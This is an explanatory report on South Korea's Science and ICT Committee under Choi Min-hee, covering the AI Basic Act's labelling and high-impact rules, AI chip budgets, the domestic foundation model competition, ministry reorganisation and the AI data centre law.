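Much of the trouble over labelling comes from the ministry's guidelines, which let a company mark AI output either visibly or with hidden, machine-readable data. A company that chooses a hidden mark must also tell people at least once, in writing or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complain that this removes most of the reason for using a hidden mark. An amendment before the subject committee would divide the labelling duty between model developers and the businesses that use the models.

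What counts as high-impact AI is also unclear. Kang asked whether loan assessment includes setting insurance premiums or automated investing, and how to treat personnel decisions other than hiring. Even when a person makes the decision, someone still has to work out how much the AI's score influenced it. Some companies are considering their own medium-risk category for services that could harm consumers but may fall outside the definition. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants the government to define "significant impact" in the Act or a binding decree, since a ministry notice gives companies less certainty.

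Politicians have also called for revision. Ahn Cheol-soo, who had introduced the earliest of the pending AI bills in 2024, wanted a review every year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*. On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee (formerly the National AI Committee) adopted principles for future AI legislation. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that lawmakers and the government had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about the first 29 months of the current Assembly, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years.

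Under the new principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or change a decree, before proposing a separate statute. They should clarify companies' existing duties rather than add new ones. The committee allowed exceptions for urgent needs such as data centres, and for misuse that threatens people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in ways that existing laws cannot handle. It also prioritised considering a separate law on defence and national security, an option the science minister had raised during the judiciary review.

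The principles support the industry's wish for predictability, but they leave room to close the gap that Kang described, because clarifying a lender's existing duties would not count as adding new ones. The ministry's grace period on fines lasts until at least 22 January 2027.

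## Oversight of the ministry, AI spending and domestic models

Besides enforcing the AI Basic Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT buys AI chips and supports companies that build domestic models. The Science and ICT Committee can check this work by reviewing the ministry's budget, auditing the ministry every autumn, questioning the minister at other sittings, and proposing changes to the law.

The committee has limited power over spending. It conducts a preliminary review of the ministry's budget, and the Special Committee on Budget and Accounts then examines the whole government's budget before the final vote. Under the constitution, the Assembly may cut spending but needs the government's consent to increase it, so the committee can ask for more money for chips but cannot guarantee it.

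At a state audit, ministers and heads of public bodies testify under oath, and the committee can file a complaint against a witness for lying or for contempt of the Assembly. It cannot order witnesses to change a policy. The same is true at ordinary sittings and confirmation hearings, although questions there put a minister's promises on record. To bind the ministry, the committee needs the full Assembly to pass a new law.

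### Chips and the AI budget

From their first audit, members of Choi Min-hee's committee pressed the ministry to spend more on AI. On 25 October 2024 Lee Jung-heon of the Democratic Party asked about a programme that helps companies get computing power. Its budget had grown from 19.7 billion won in 2020 to 32.5 billion in 2022, then fallen to 13.2 billion in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Regarding AI support budget cuts, "We will look into it"* reports that the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, promised to check the details. Yoo also thought the government's plan for a national computing centre, costing up to 2 trillion won by 2030, was too slow.

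In its review of the 2025 budget, the responsible standing committee, presumably Choi's, approved much larger sums, including 321.7 billion won for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, and 95.7 billion won for a district to demonstrate uses of AI. Committee approval did not settle the funding, and in February 2025 The Asia Business Daily, in *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought*, expected these projects to form the basis of a supplementary budget that the parties were still discussing.

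Choi spoke about that budget on 4 February, at a Democratic Party meeting on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. She said China was pledging 690 trillion won for AI and President Trump was proposing 700 trillion, while the request for AI research in South Korea was only 1 trillion. She added that the Assembly would secure the money as soon as possible and support it with legislation.

Her comparison exaggerated the gap. The American figure presumably refers to Stargate, a plan for private companies to invest $500 billion over four years, while the Korean figure was a single request for public money. But her point about scale was reasonable. Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver's AI centre, told the same meeting that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about 1 trillion won, or up to 2 trillion with the networks to connect them. At that price, the 321.7 billion won would have bought about 6,400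 chips, without the networks.

The parties largely agreed on this. On the same day, Yoo, a minister in a People Power Party government, said that 1 trillion won for AI was not excessive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Securing 15,000 GPUs Within This Year"*. Two weeks later, Choi and nine other committee members visited Naver and issued a joint cross-party statement promising to help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Naver asked for more public funding during the visit, including for GPUs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver-Found Lawmakers*.

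The government then raised its GPU targets quickly. Yoo had wanted 15,000 GPUs in 2025 and 30,000 by early 2027. At the audit of 13 October 2025, the next minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised 50,000 by 2028 and, counting private purchases, 200,000 by 2030. Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025) also reports that Bae put the 2026 AI budget at 10.1 trillion won, about three times the previous year's.

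The final amount was 9.9 trillion won, or $6.7 billion, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025). The small cut is weak evidence about Choi's committee, because several other committees also handle AI spending. Almost every ministry had added AI projects to its budget. In November 2025 Han Byung-do, the chair of a budget subcommittee, told the finance ministry to list them all so that members could look for overlaps, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over "Everyone Allocating AI Budgets"*. A committee that sees mainly one ministry's budget cannot easily find such overlaps.

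### The domestic foundation model project

Part of this money supports sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity that a country builds and controls itself. The ministry's main effort is a competition to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. The target is at least 95% of the performance of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily. OpenAI keeps replacing the models behind ChatGPT, so a team could reach 95% of one version's performance and still be far behind the latest version when it releases its own model.

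Public support for the winners is worth more than 200 billion won, covering data, rented GPUs and staff, according to the business newspaper 헤럴드경제. That is about 2% of one year's AI budget. The government has also allocated 3,000 of its own GPUs to the project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee Vice Chairman*. The judges have eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI, the AI subsidiary of the game company NCSoft. They are due to choose the final two teams in February 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*.

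The ministry runs the competition, and the committee's role is to question the ministry. Bae told Choi's committee at the confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025 that South Korea had to create sovereign AI by the following year, according to Financial News' *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon* (2025). At the October audit, Bae promised to spread domestic models through the economy. The committee could hold Bae to these statements, but they did not specify how good a model had to be to justify the money.

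That question became more pressing after Choi left the chair. In June 2026 the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which strengthened the case for domestic models. Ha, by then vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, cited the restriction in August as a reason to keep building them. But *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) also reports that Ha wanted to review whether the project was still viable. Critics doubted that the models could compete with the best foreign ones and asked who would use them after the competition. Ha had worked for Naver Cloud, one of the losing entrants, but the ministry had similar doubts, and an official told Edaily that it was considering concentrating support on fewer companies.

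Ahn Cheol-soo thought the emphasis was wrong. In a July 2026 interview with The Asia Business Daily, he accepted that South Korea needed core AI skills but wanted it to build applications on open-source and foreign models, much as Korean companies had built word processors and web portals on Microsoft's systems. This would be cheaper, but it would expose the country to the kind of restriction Ha feared. The risk is lower for open-source models, because a government cannot easily withdraw one that people have already downloaded.

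Choi has made no known statement on sovereign AI itself. The closest is her February 2025 call for a larger budget, in which she did not say whether South Korea should build its own general-purpose models.

### Choi's bill to reorganise the ministry

On 16 April 2025, seven weeks before a presidential election, Choi introduced an amendment to the Government Organization Act. It would have renamed the Ministry of Science and ICT as the Ministry of Science, Technology, Information, Communications and Artificial Intelligence, and made its minister a deputy prime minister responsible for coordinating AI and science policy across the government. The bill would also have moved the ministry's broadcasting duties to the Korea Communications Commission and created a separate postal agency.

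Choi argued that broadcasting policy was fundamentally different from AI and science policy, so the government would work more efficiently if different bodies handled them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Chairperson Choi Min-hee of the Science and Technology Committee Proposes Bill*, she wanted the commission to take full responsibility for broadcasting while the ministry focused on promoting AI and science. The transfer was also meant to make broadcasting policy more independent and fair.

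The government later adopted part of this plan. On 30 September 2025 the cabinet approved a reorganisation that made the science minister a deputy prime minister, created an AI policy division and let the ministry direct other government bodies on AI. The ministry kept its name. MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025) links the change to a campaign pledge by President Lee Jae-myung. Choi had proposed the promotion before Lee took office, but both belonged to the same party and may have drawn on ideas already circulating there.

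In July 2025 the new government's planning committee set up a council for separate talks on reorganising broadcasting policy, regulation and promotion, according to Financial News' *National Planning Committee Signals Media Policy Restructuring* (2025).

Choi's bill addressed coordination better than supervision. It would have given one ministry more power to promote AI while that ministry also enforced the AI Basic Act. The bill did not include the independent supervisor that the National Human Rights Commission had recommended.

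### The amendment of December 2025

The Assembly first amended the AI Basic Act on 30 December 2025, 23 days before the Act took effect. Choi still chaired the committee responsible for the Act. The amendment would normally have gone through that committee, but it is unclear what she or the committee contributed to the text.

Most of the changes support the industry or help people use AI. According to Shin & Kim, public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy goods or services. The government can use a public venture fund to support AI start-ups, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the minister's permission. The amendment also reorganised the National AI Strategy Committee and gave people who have difficulty using AI a say in policy and help with its cost. Some provisions took effect with the Act, and the ministry scheduled the rest to take effect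 on 21 July 2026, after it had written the detailed rules.

Those rules matter because the amendment left key terms undefined. The ministry's draft of May 2026 counted job seekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul area among the people who need help. It also let an industry association certify which products qualify for priority in public purchasing. This saves officials from judging the technology themselves, but the association has an interest in certifying generously.

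Yoo (2025) points out in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* that the Assembly did not change the Act's duties or penalties. Bae had suggested in July that the grace period on fines could be written into the law, but the Assembly left it to the ministry, which can extend or end it without asking the committee.

### The AI data centre law

Choi had a more visible part in the law on AI data centres. Lawmakers from three parties had introduced six bills on the subject since May 2025. Companies complained that permits took too long, and electricity makes up 40 to 60% of a data centre's operating costs. The rationale for one of the bills, which the committee's subcommittee took up on 24 February 2026, was that a data centre next to a power station could still be unable to buy its electricity directly. The Gyeonggi provincial assembly's legislative digest summarises the bill (경기도의회, 2026).

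The subcommittee's merged text would let data centres outside the Seoul area buy power directly from plants that burn liquefied natural gas. The climate and energy ministry objected that other industries would demand the same treatment. At the full committee's meeting on 14 April, Noh Jong-myeon of the Democratic Party asked for more discussion, warning that the bill might fail in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee and come back. Kim Hyun, also a Democrat, replied that the ministries could keep negotiating while the judiciary committee had the bill.

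Choi acknowledged that Noh had a point but said, "For now, we will pass the bill at the committee level," according to Digital Today. The committee approved it that day.

Her decision saved time, but it sent the bill on with the dispute over the LNG provision unresolved, leaving the judiciary committee to decide it. The full Assembly passed the law on 7 May, just over three weeks later, after the judiciary committee had removed the provision. Shin & Kim explain that members feared tying gas plants to particular customers would strain the national grid. This was a question of energy policy, well outside the judiciary committee's narrow legal review.

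The final law allows direct purchases of electricity only from renewable sources. Data centres outside the Seoul area need no grid impact assessment if they are below a size that the government will set by decree. A company can apply to the science ministry for all its permits at once. If the responsible agency does not refuse a permit in time, the company gets it automatically. The deadline is 150 days for a grid assessment and 90 days for consultation on an energy plan.

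This deadline worries civic groups most. Lee Sun-mi of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy said agencies would have to approve applications without examining them properly. The rule also covers fire safety, which matters in buildings full of high-voltage batteries. BizHankook's *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly* (2026) reports that the judiciary committee added a safeguard requiring the National AI Strategy Committee to approve the use of the combined procedure first. That may stop some weak projects, but the strategy committee is unlikely to catch a fire risk that the fire authorities missed.

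The government promulgated the law on 9 June 2026, near the end of Choi's term, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act*. In May the ministry had expected it to take effect after nine months, in February 2027, but nine months from promulgation is March 2027.

### Whether broadcasting disputes crowded out AI

In the July 2026 interview, Ahn said the committee's broadcasting disputes had delayed AI legislation, and that South Korea could otherwise have passed an AI law before the EU did. Ahn called for separate committees for science and broadcasting.

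EU governments gave their AI law final approval on 21 May 2024, before the new Assembly's term began, so the claim about the EU does not fit Choi's committee. South Korea had already lost any chance of being first under the previous Assembly, where Ahn had also sponsored a bill. Choi's committee then took less than six months, at a pace set mostly by the party leaders.

Arguments over broadcasting did not stop the parties from agreeing on other subjects. At the 2024 audit, an employee of the broadcaster MBC collapsed, and the committee prepared a contempt complaint against the acting head of the Korea Communications Commission. Weeks later, the same members approved the AI Basic Act and a digital inclusion law with cross-party agreement, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act*. The data centre law took longer, but the known dispute over it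 was about electricity.

Ahn's criticism is more convincing for the audits. A committee can schedule another meeting for a bill, but an audit has a fixed number of days, and members may have to wait a year for another chance. In October 2025, a controversy over the wedding of Choi's daughter, held during the audit, disrupted the proceedings. That dispute was about the chair rather than broadcasting policy, but it also took up audit time.

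The disruption did not stop oversight entirely. 정 (2026), in the column *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다*, recalls that Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party kept asking about policy, including the science minister's promotion to deputy prime minister and how the government would monitor its AI spending. Bae had already answered questions about the GPU targets and the AI budget on 13 October.

Similar disruptions continued under Choi's successor, Song Ki-heon. The argument of 8 September 2026 over Lee Jin-sook, the former head of the broadcasting regulator, delayed other business until about 3 p.m., according to 서. On 12 October, a motion to exclude Lee over a conflict of interest temporarily halted the audit, according to 최 (2026) in *김종철 "알고리즘 투명성 확보"…이진숙 제척 논란에 국감 한때 중단*. This suggests that the committee's double remit and the hostility between the parties caused much of the trouble, regardless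 of who was chair.

Separate committees would protect science from some of these arguments. Ahn thought the Assembly could create them without more money or staff. Choi had made a similar case in April 2025 for separating the two subjects within the government, but her bill did not propose splitting the committee.

A split would also cause problems for AI regulation, because some of the rules involve both broadcasting and science. At the October 2026 audit, the broadcasting regulator was planning its own labels for AI-generated content, while the science ministry enforces the labelling duty in the AI Basic Act. Two committees could easily write conflicting rules for the same video. In February 2025, Kim Hyun counted seven standing committees whose work involved AI, and a split would add another.
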